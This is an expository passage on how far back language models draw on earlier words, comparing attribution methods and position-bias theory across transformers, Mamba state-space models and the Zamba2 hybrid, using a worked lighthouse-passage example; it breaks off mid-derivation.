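# How far back language models draw on earlier words: attribution across context in transformers and state-space models

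## The question and the model types compared

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word of a text, using the words before it. Researchers call this task next-word prediction. Here is a short passage that stops just before a word:

> Ilse Brandt took over the lighthouse in the autumn of 1911. The supply boat came once a fortnight, the stove smoked, and the winter was long. In March an inspector climbed the stairs, read through the log book and shook hands with

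A reader who saw only the last three words would expect a person next, or a word like "the" or "her" that introduces one, but couldn't tell which person. The name "Ilse" is at the far end of the passage, at distance 41 if "with" is counted as 0. A model that gives "Ilse" a high probability here has used both ends of the text.

How much does each of the 42 words contribute to the prediction, and how does that contribution change with distance? Attribution methods are meant to measure this by scoring each input word for its part in a given output. The answer could well depend on the model's design, because the main designs store earlier words differently. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier word, a state-space model compresses them all into a memory of fixed size, and a hybrid model combines the two.

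### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A rare name like "Ilse" might be one token for one model and two for another, so distances in tokens are not exactly comparable between models. The state-space models in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) use the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, while the Zamba2 hybrids use the one from Mistral-7B.

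The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After each layer there is still one vector for each position in the text, called the hidden state at that position and depth. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Anything "Ilse" contributes to the prediction must therefore have reached the final position, "with", by the end of the last layer.

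Much of a transformer cannot move information from one position to another. Every layer contains a feed-forward network, also known as an MLP, which applies the same function to each position separately. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers at all, which can only predict the next token from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot use a name given several sentences earlier. Any longer dependence has to pass through the part of a layer that mixes information between positions, which is where transformers and state-space models differ.

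### Causal attention

In a transformer the mixing part is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first model that relied on it entirely. At each position the layer computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns these scores into weights:

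$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, vectors with many entries would produce large scores, and nearly all the weight would fall on a single token.

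For the whole text at once, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the same computation in matrix form:

$$\text{Attn}(H) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $H$ holds the hidden states, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values. The causal mask $M$ is zero where position $s$ is at or before position $t$ and minus infinity elsewhere, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Row $t$ of the softmax is then a probability distribution over the tokens up to and including position $t$.

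Distance does not appear in this formula. It matters only through the position information that designers add to the vectors and any preferences the model learns in training. Information from "Ilse" can reach "with" in one step, even from a thousand words away. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring attention to recurrent networks, where the number of steps grows with distance.

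Each row of weights sums to one, however, so more weight on one word leaves less for the others. If attention were spread evenly over the passage, and each word were one token, "Ilse" would get 1/42 of the weight, or about 2.4%. Transformers ease this trade-off by running several attention heads in parallel in each layer (eight in the original design). Each head has its own queries and keys, so one can put most of its weight on the previous word while another puts most of its weight on the name.

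This access to earlier tokens is not entirely direct, because attention retrieves the hidden state at position $s$, and after the first layer that state already contains information from still earlier positions. A large weight on "Brandt" may therefore bring in information about "Ilse", which is one reason attention weights are not attributions in themselves.

### The state-space recurrence and Mamba's selection

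A transformer generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store, the KV cache, grows with every token. State-space models avoid the growth. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models through the Lens*, write the common form of these models as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t)$$

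where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ and $y_t$ the output. The vector $h_t$ is the memory. Papers on state-space models often call it the hidden state too, but "memory state" keeps it apart from the vectors in the residual stream. At each token the layer multiplies the old memory by $A_t$ and adds a term for the new input. The memory has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand.

Substituting the formula into itself shows what is left of an earlier token $s$ by the time the layer gets to $t$:

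$$A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, \Delta_s b_s(x_s)$$

If each word is one token, the contribution of "Ilse" has gone through 41 such multiplications by the time the model reaches "with". In Mamba, the multipliers are the diagonal entries of $A_t$, which all lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that influence fades exponentially with distance. Gu and Dao argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context. They describe recurrent models as efficient, but only as good as the summary held in memory.

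Earlier state-space models such as S4 used the same $A$, $b$, $c$ and $\Delta$ at every position. The stove and the supply boat would therefore wear away the memory of the name at the same rate as anything else, regardless of their importance to the story. Gu and Dao instead computed several of these quantities from the current input, a change they call selection. The input-dependent $b$ and $c$ (written $B$ and $C$ in their paper) control what enters and leaves the memory. $\Delta_t$ matters most, because Mamba sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ with $A$ negative. A large $\Delta_t$ wipes the old memory and writes the current token in strongly, while a small one leaves the memory nearly unchanged and ignores the token.

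Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with a memory of one number per channel, the recurrence reduces to a gate:

$$g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate opens almost fully at "Ilse" and then stays at 0.1 for the next 41 words. The share of the name still in memory at "with" is $0.9^{41}$, or about 1.3%. If the gate stays at 0.01 instead, the share is $0.99^{41}$, or about 66%. A selective model can therefore retain a word for a long time, provided that its gate stays nearly closed for the words that follow.

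Selection still differs from attention in its timing. The gate at each word depends only on the text up to that word, so the layer has already kept or lost the name by the time it reaches "shook hands with". An attention layer scores the name afterwards, using a query that depends on the later words.

Mamba-1.4B, the state-space model compared with transformers and Zamba2, stacks 48 blocks of this kind and has no attention. Each block also contains a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. Mamba-2, the second generation, has a simpler update. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as scaling down the past state by a single input-dependent factor between 0 and 1.

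### Zamba2 and other hybrids

Hybrids use a little memory for attention and do the rest of the mixing through recurrence. Jamba, an early large hybrid, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, according to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025). The most relevant hybrid for this report is Zyphra's Zamba2-1.2B. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a backbone of Mamba-2 layers with a single attention block that the model uses repeatedly.

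Of Zamba2-1.2B's 38 layers, 32 have only a Mamba-2 block, and the other six also run the shared block. vLLM, a software library for running language models, documents that the model projects the shared block's output and adds it to the input of that layer's Mamba-2 block. All six uses of the shared block have the same set of weights, though descriptions of the model sometimes call them "six attention blocks". (The larger Zamba2 models alternate between two sets.) The six uses can produce different attention patterns because their inputs differ and each has its own low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction to the shared weights.

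The shared block also receives the original embeddings, a feature that goes back to the first Zamba model. In *Zamba* (2024), the block's input at layer $l$ is the current residual stream, $x_l$, concatenated with the original embedding, $x_0$. The block applies attention and then an MLP to this double vector, normalising before each, and a layer-specific linear map returns the result to the residual stream. Even deep in the network, attention can therefore use the original embedding of "Ilse" at that word's position, alongside the representation that later layers have computed there. Zyphra's *Model Card for Zamba2-1.2B* reports that this improved performance, "likely due to better maintenance of information across depth". In the lighthouse passage, the model can fetch the name directly each of the six times it applies attention, and the recurrence carries information the rest of the time.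 Only those six uses of attention need a KV cache, a saving that Glorioso and colleagues put at a factor of six compared with similar transformers.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) has the broadest comparison of attributions across the three types. Its main analysis uses five models, all with hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The context length is in thousands of tokens.

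| Model | Type | Layers | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | Transformer | 18 | 4K |
| Gemma-2B | Transformer | 18 | 8K |
| Llama3.2-1B | Transformer | 16 | 128K |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 48 | 2K |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 38 | 4K |

These models differ in much more than how they mix tokens. Mamba-1.4B has three times as many layers as Llama3.2-1B. Gu and Dao trained their models on 300 billion tokens, whereas Zamba2-1.2B was trained on 3 trillion. Architecture is therefore only one possible reason for a difference in attributions between two rows of the table. These differences also make any agreement harder to explain by a shared training recipe.

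All five models are small, and Zamba2 dates from 2024. Developers have since released more hybrids, some of them much larger. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two from 2026, Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid. Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba with a transformer and is meant for agents. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) dates Olmo Hybrid to March. *Mamba-3* (2026) changes the recurrence by introducing complex-valued state transitions, and reports strong language modelling in both pure state-space models and hybrids. Findings about Mamba-1.4B or Zamba2-1.2B may not hold for these newer designs.

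### Reach, use and need

"How far back does the model look?" runs together three questions, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

Reach is whether a change to a distant word could alter a model's output enough to matter. A transformer's architecture allows this at any distance within the context length. For Mamba, it depends on what remains in its memory.

Use refers to which earlier words a trained model draws on in a particular text. A transformer could put nearly all its weight on "shook hands with" and predict "the", leaving the name unused even though it is within reach.

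How much a model needs distant words depends on how much they help predict the text. "Book" is a good guess after "read through the log" even without the first sentence, but the first sentence helps a lot in predicting what follows "shook hands with". Wang and colleagues remark that generating natural language mostly requires recent context. If so, a model can lose distant information and still predict well on average, because few of its predictions would suffer.

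Recall tests, which plant a fact in a long text and ask for it later, mainly measure reach. Attribution scores and word swaps measure use. Experiments that delete or scramble earlier text come closest to measuring need, but their results depend on the model tested. If the model could not use the distant text, deleting it would not worsen its predictions, however informative the text was. Low attribution on distant words is also ambiguous. In Mamba, it might mean that the memory had lost those words, or only that predicting the next word, such as "book", did not require them.

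## How attribution and its spread are measured

An attribution method needs a target, which is one number computed from the model's output. For the lighthouse passage, the target could be the log-probability of "Ilse" as the next word, or the word's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Another common target is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the word that actually came next. Let $F(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the target, where $x_s$ is the embedding of token $s$, a vector with entries $x_{s,d}$. The method gives each token a score for its contribution to $F$.

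Some attribution methods compute the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding. Others track how the target output changes as the whole input is gradually introduced from an empty baseline, and still others remove the token. These methods can give very different scores for the same token in the same model.

### Gradients at a single point

The simplest score is the size of a derivative. For the output $y_t$ of a state-space layer and an earlier input $x_s$, Wang and colleagues define the influence score as

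$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right|$$

The derivative of the output $y_t$ with respect to the input $x_s$ is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. This definition covers one channel at a time, so $x_s$ and $y_t$ are single numbers. With whole vectors the derivative is a matrix, and researchers have to choose a norm to measure its size. Computing the derivatives of a single target with respect to every token takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

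The absolute value removes the sign, so a word that counted against the prediction can score as high as one that supported it. Saturation is a bigger problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, even though removing the input would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a model is certain of "Ilse", a small change in the name's embedding might barely affect the prediction, although the name is the whole reason for the certainty.

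Gradient × Input multiplies the derivative by the input itself:

$$\text{GI}_s = \sum_d x_{s,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{s,d}}$$

In a linear model, where each input has a fixed coefficient, the product of gradient and input is exactly what the input adds to the output. The score keeps its sign and takes no more compute than the influence score. It doesn't solve saturation, since an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 is still zero. It can also overshoot, as with $x^2$, where it gives $2x^2$, double the output.

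Something similar happens inside a transformer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined whether the scores still add up to the same total after passing through each component, and found two places where they don't. In an attention head, the output is a product of weights and token vectors, and both depend on the same words. The other place is LayerNorm, which rescales vectors to a standard variance. Doubling the input to LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, so a step in the direction of the input has almost no effect. They prove that the total before LayerNorm is the total after it times

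$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 survives. In most current designs the residual stream carries a copy of each vector past the normalisation, so tokens still get non-zero scores, but nothing guarantees that these scores add up to the output.

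To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants when computing the gradient, then apply Gradient × Input as usual. The drawback is that a word gets no credit for directing attention. If "shook hands with" causes an attention head to attend to the name "Ilse", the name gets credit, but "shook hands with" gets none for directing the head there. Mamba needs different rules, which depend on its recurrence.

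### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$ that is supposed to carry no information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_s = \sum_d (x_{s,d} - x'_{s,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{s,d}}\, d\alpha$$

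In the saturating example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output.

The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the log-probability of "Ilse" were −9 at the baseline and −2 with the passage included, the scores of all 42 words would sum to 7. Scores computed along any path from baseline to input have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

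Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Proietti and colleagues used 20 steps to compare the five models introduced earlier. In the saturating example, 20 steps give 0.9 instead of 1, and five steps give 0.8 (counting the slope at the corner as zero). Researchers can detect such errors by comparing the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$.

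Using more steps doesn't solve the problem of choosing a baseline. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros for every token. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that this is not a valid input to a language model, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points between the baseline and the actual input aren't words either, so the gradients come partly from inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

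Even with a good baseline, completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value throughout the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The same problem arises when a prediction needs both "Ilse" and "shook hands with".

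*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a way of steadying erratic scores: add random noise to the input, compute the attribution, and average over many noisy copies.

$$\text{SG}_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_s(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)$$

Here $A_s$ can be any attribution method, and the technique takes $K$ times as much computation as that method alone. It comes from image recognition, where *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20% of the input's range. Proietti and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients with five copies and five steps each. That takes 25 gradient computations, close to the 20 for their plain Integrated Gradients, but each of the five estimates is much coarser.

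It isn't clear what the averaging removes. *SmoothGrad* conjectures that noisy gradients cause noisy attributions, but allows that the improvement may have other causes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the model. If it does, smoothing removes part of what the attribution should show. So a peak in an attribution profile that disappears under SmoothGrad could have been an artefact or a real but fine-grained dependence on particular words. This matters for Mamba because Integrated Gradients is unstable on it.

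### Layer conductance

The scores so far belong to input tokens. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients to units inside the network, using the chain rule to compute how much of the attribution flows through each one. They called this quantity conductance. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, add it up over all entries of the hidden state at one position, which gives the layer conductance of position $s$ at layer $\ell$:

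$$C_\ell(s) = \int_0^1 \nabla_{h_{\ell,s}} F \cdot h'_{\ell,s}(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input again moves from zero embeddings to the real text. The first factor is the sensitivity of the prediction to the hidden state, and the second is the rate at which the hidden state changes as $\alpha$ increases. The conductances within any one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as the input scores do.

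Conductance was slow to compute at first, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that conductance equals Integrated Gradients along the path that the hidden states follow. At each step, software only has to multiply the gradient at the hidden state by the change in that state since the previous step. Computing time then grows linearly with the number of steps, as it does for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Rahimi and colleagues still need a lot of computation, because they run a full forward and backward pass for every stretch of text and every layer.

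To test whether conductance predicts the effect of switching a unit off, Dhamdhere and colleagues disabled groups of units (filters) one at a time in an image classifier. The correlation between score and effect was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the simpler gradient × activation. They argue that the test favours the simpler score, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues disabled a tenth of a layer's units together in a digit classifier, and conductance predicted the effect no better than the gradient times the change in activation. They warn against generalising from this result, since the simpler score is prone to saturation. Still, completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so an individual score need not match the effect of removing that unit.

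A conductance score also applies to a position rather than a word, so a high score at "Brandt" in a middle layer could be due to "Brandt" or to "Ilse".

### Leave-one-out deletion

The most direct way to find out what a word contributes is to remove it and run the model again:

$$\text{LOO}_s = F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{s-1},x_{s+1},\dots,x_n)$$

This method requires no gradient or baseline embedding. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ runs on top of the original one. A 640-word context, the length Proietti and colleagues started from, would take at least 640 runs per prediction.

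Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a cheaper estimate. They give each token a dial that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (absent) and reduces the token's part in every attention head. They then write the target as a power series in the dial settings. An ordinary gradient gives the first-order terms exactly, and derivatives in random directions give estimates of the rest. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

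$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

whatever the length of the text. (Each evaluation costs more than an ordinary run.) They also prove that, among methods that query the model in this way, none can do better by more than a constant factor. Their test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is small, with a prompt of 12 short passages of which one contained the answer to a question. The terms did shrink over the four orders they measured, and removing the passage with the answer lowered the log-probability of the reply most. Liaw and colleagues call these experiments a proof of concept and note that for 12 passages it may be quicker to delete each one in turn.

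A word can be removed in more than one way. Deleting it from the text moves every earlier word one position closer to the end, so the measured effect combines the loss of the word with the change in distances. Liaw and colleagues avoid this by hiding the token from every attention head while keeping the positions of the others. Their masking relies on attention, so a pure state-space model would need another method. In either case the remaining text may be ungrammatical, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score can drop because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. Word-swap experiments avoid leaving a gap by replacing the word with another.

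Redundancy is harder to correct for. Suppose the lighthouse passage named Ilse twice. Deleting either mention alone would barely change the prediction, because the other would remain, so both would score near zero even though the model depends on the name.

### Why attention weights are not attributions

Attention weights can be a misleading substitute for attribution scores, even though a transformer already computes them and each row sums to one. A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its value vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their values, as single numbers, are 0.01 and 1. The first token then adds 0.009 and the second 0.1, so the second contributes about eleven times as much with a ninth of the weight.

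Attention weights also don't show what information from "Ilse" is already in the representation of "Brandt". Rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the token-mixing matrices of successive layers, so that the attribution to "Ilse" includes information that passes through "Brandt". It still doesn't account for the size of the values or how the feed-forward networks transform them. Rahimi and colleagues therefore treat rollout as evidence of how information moves through the model, and use conductance to measure contributions to the prediction. They also cite Pascual and colleagues, who found a marked mismatch between attention and gradient attribution in the language model BERT.

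Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that in recurrent networks with added attention, a word can reach the output through the memory as well as through attention. Similarly, Zamba2's Mamba-2 layers carry information that doesn't appear in its attention weights. Mamba-1.4B has no attention weights, so they can't be used to compare all three model types.

### Signed and absolute scores

All the attribution methods above except the influence score can return negative numbers. The meaning of the sign depends on the target. Rahimi and colleagues use a logit, so a word that supports the prediction gets a positive score. Proietti and colleagues use the loss, which falls when a prediction improves, so a helpful word tends to get a negative score.

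*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

 

Absolute values of the scores no longer add up to that total, but average distances are hard to interpret without them. Suppose the most recent word scores 1 and a word at distance 9 scores −0.9. The signed average distance is $(0 \times 1 - 9 \times 0.9)/(1 - 0.9) = -81$, which is not a possible distance. With absolute values, the average is about 4.3.

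Taking absolute values also makes noise look like broad attribution. If 20 words in a 640-word context each score 1 and the other 620 score 0.05 or −0.05 at random, the small scores roughly cancel when they keep their signs. As absolute values, they add up to 31, more than the total of 20 for the words that matter. Covering 60% of the total then takes 232 words instead of 12. A model with noisier gradients can therefore seem to draw on more of its context.

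A word's score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after its token scores are added. Proietti and colleagues add up the token scores within each word, which preserves completeness. If the two pieces of "Ilse" scored 0.3 and −0.2, the word would get 0.1, or 0.5 if absolute values were taken first.

### Centre of mass and spread

Once every word has a score $a_i \ge 0$ and a distance $d_i$, a few statistics can summarise the profile. Proietti and colleagues use the centre of mass, which is the average distance weighted by attribution, and the positional standard deviation around it:

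$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_i d_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i\,(d_i - \text{CoM})^2}{\sum_i a_i}}$$

They also rank the words by score and, for each threshold $t$, find the smallest number of words that together hold $t$% of the attribution. They then plot this number against $t$ and use the area under the curve as a single measure of spread.

Rahimi and colleagues directly measure attribution at both ends of the context. The primacy fraction is the share of attribution on the first 20% of positions, and the recency fraction is the share on the last 20%. In a ten-word window, each fraction covers two positions, so evenly spread attribution gives 0.2 for both.

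These statistics can disagree even for very simple profiles. The table compares three ways of spreading attribution over distances 0 to 9.

| Profile | Centre of mass | Words to reach 60% | Standard deviation | First 20% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at distance 4, half at 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at distance 0, half at 9 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even over all ten words | 4.5 | 6 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

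The centre of mass is the same in all three rows. By word count, the even profile is the widest and the other two are equally narrow. By standard deviation, the profile that uses only the two ends is the widest. A model with a U-shaped profile can therefore have a high standard deviation while relying on very few words, so readers need to know which statistic "spread" refers to.

The standard deviation also depends on context length. An even profile has a standard deviation of 2.9 over ten words and about 185 over 640. Averaging profiles across texts can also mislead. If all the attribution falls on distance 0 in half the texts and on distance 9 in the other half, the average profile has a standard deviation of 4.5, although the standard deviation within each text is zero.

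Proietti and colleagues select the top words that together hold a set share of the attribution, such as 60%, and plot the proportion of words at each distance that were selected. The height of a peak therefore shows how often words at that distance were selected, not how much attribution they received. The largest distances also occur in fewer contexts, so a tall peak there may account for little of the total attribution.

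### Three meanings of "attribution at a layer"

A study that reports attribution "at layer 10" could be measuring any of three things:

- **Inputs to a hidden state:** how much each input token contributed to the vector at the last position after layer 10.
- **Positions to the final output:** how much the prediction depends on each position's hidden state at layer 10. Layer conductance measures this.
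- **Inputs to a readout:** how much each input token contributed to the output of a separate predictor that researchers trained on layer 10's hidden states.

A tiny network shows how much the choice matters. It has three tokens and two layers. In each layer, every position keeps half of its own vector and takes the other half from the plain average of all positions up to and including itself. Each layer therefore applies the matrix

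$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last position keeps 1/2 of itself and gets back another 1/6 through the average, for a total of 2/3. After two layers the mixture is $M^2$, whose bottom row is (0.319, 0.236, 0.444). If all three tokens start with the same value and the final output is the last position's vector, the shares for the first, middle and last token or position are as follows.

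| Depth | Input tokens' shares of the last hidden state | Positions' shares of the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0, 0, 1 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 |
| After layer 1 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 |
| After layer 2 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last token's share of the last hidden state falls with depth, from 1 to 0.667 to 0.444, because each layer mixes in more of the earlier text. Over the same depths, the last position's share of the final output rises from 0.444 to 0.667 to 1, because information at earlier positions has fewer layers left in which to reach the last position, and none after the last layer. In the same network, the positional standard deviation therefore rises with depth for the first share (0 to 0.76 to 0.87, middle column) and falls for the second (0.87 to 0.76 to 0, right-hand column). Neither trend requires a learned preference for recent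 words.

Attribution shares measured through a readout depend on the readout as well as the hidden state. Suppose researchers train a linear readout on the hidden state after layer 2, and it responds equally to the first two tokens' vectors but not at all to the last token's. The shares become 0.575, 0.425 and 0, although the last token still makes up 44% of the hidden state. A different readout on the same layer could give quite different shares.

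Rahimi and colleagues measure how positions at each layer contribute to the final output, so recency should rise somewhat with depth because of the geometry alone. Proietti and colleagues use a trained readout for one of their two tasks, predicting readers' brain activity from a layer's hidden states. For the other task, next-word prediction, they report results at early, middle and late layers, but the scores they describe run from the loss at the model's output back to the input words. They do not make clear where the chosen layer enters that calculation, so their layer trends for next-word prediction are hard to compare with those from conductance.

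## Theory of transformers: why the first and last words carry most influence

Within one layer, the causal mask gives no word an advantage at the last position. If attention is spread evenly, "Ilse" gets the same weight at "with" as "stove" or "winter". If a second layer also spreads attention evenly, "Ilse" ends up with the largest share of any word, even though neither layer weights it more heavily than the others. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) remarks that for a long time few researchers analysed how the mask affects the flow of information, because it seemed such a minor detail.

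### How depth adds to the first word's share

Take three tokens, and suppose that each layer replaces every vector with the plain average of all vectors up to and including its own position. There is no residual stream for now. Each layer then applies

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never changes. After one layer, half of the second position's vector comes from the first token. In layer 2, the third position therefore receives the first token's content directly, through the second position, and through its own vector from layer 1. After two layers, the first, second and third tokens contribute 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111 of the third position's vector (the bottom row of $M^2$). After a third layer, these shares are 0.787, 0.176 and 0.037.

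Multiplying the layers in this way is called rollout, and the bottom row gives each input token's share at the position that predicts the next word. In the lighthouse passage, with one token per word, the share of "Ilse" at "with" rises from 2.4% after one layer to 10% after two, 24% after three and 41% after four. The share of "with" falls to 0.06% after two layers.

Counting routes leads to the same conclusion. In two layers, information from "Ilse" can reach "with" through any of the 42 words, whereas information from "with" can only stay in place. In $T$ layers, a word at distance $x$ has $\binom{T-1+x}{x}$ routes to the last position, and this number grows with both distance and depth.

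### Collapse onto the first token

Trained attention is not uniform, and a head could learn to put nearly all its weight on recent words. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, without a residual path, this only delays the drift. They assume the query and key weight matrices stay bounded and the value matrices do not make the vectors grow without limit. Attention scores then stay within a fixed range, and because softmax never returns exactly zero, every weight the mask allows is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.

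The rest of the proof is short. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of input token $j$ in the vector at position $i$ after $t$ layers. In the next layer, position $i$ gives at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of its weight to the $j-1$ positions before $j$. Those positions contain nothing of token $j$, because the mask hides it from them. At most $1-(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the weight can carry token $j$ forward, and repeating the argument layer by layer gives

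$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \qquad \text{for } j > 1$$

with a constant $C$ below 1. The share of every token except the first goes to zero as layers are added, and the first token ends up with everything.

Wu and colleagues prove similar results for two other masks. A sliding window, which lets each token see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, still leads to collapse onto the first token of the text, but a narrow window slows the collapse. If all tokens can see a prefix of $K$ tokens, the shares converge on those $K$ tokens as a group.

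Such proofs guarantee only a very slow collapse. They give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of $1/(n e^{B})$, where $n$ is the text length and $B$ is the largest possible difference between two scores in a row. With 256 tokens and $B = 10$, the bound is about 0.0000002, and the theorem then guarantees that 80 layers reduce the last token's share by about 0.4%. Real transformers have dozens of layers rather than infinitely many, and their measured influence does not collapse. Wu and colleagues named this mismatch as an open problem.

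### A closed form for uniform averaging

The uniform case describes a transformer before training. With random weights, the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero, so softmax gives nearly equal weight to every visible token. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the resulting profile for any number of layers $H$.

Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text, so that 0 is the start and 1 is the last token. In a very long text the shares become a density $\rho_H(x)$, which equals 1 everywhere if influence is even. One layer gives exactly that, $\rho_1(x) = 1$. With one more layer, influence from $x$ has to pass through some position $z$ between $x$ and the end. The last position gives every $z$ equal weight, and $z$ has already collected $\frac{1}{z}\frac{(\ln z/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$ from $x$. Adding up over $z$,

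$$\rho_{H+1}(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,\frac{(\ln z/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}\,dz = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H}}{H!}$$

since the substitution $u = \ln(z/x)$ turns the integrand into a power of $u$. For $H$ layers, then,

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

Four layers are enough to make the profile extremely lopsided:

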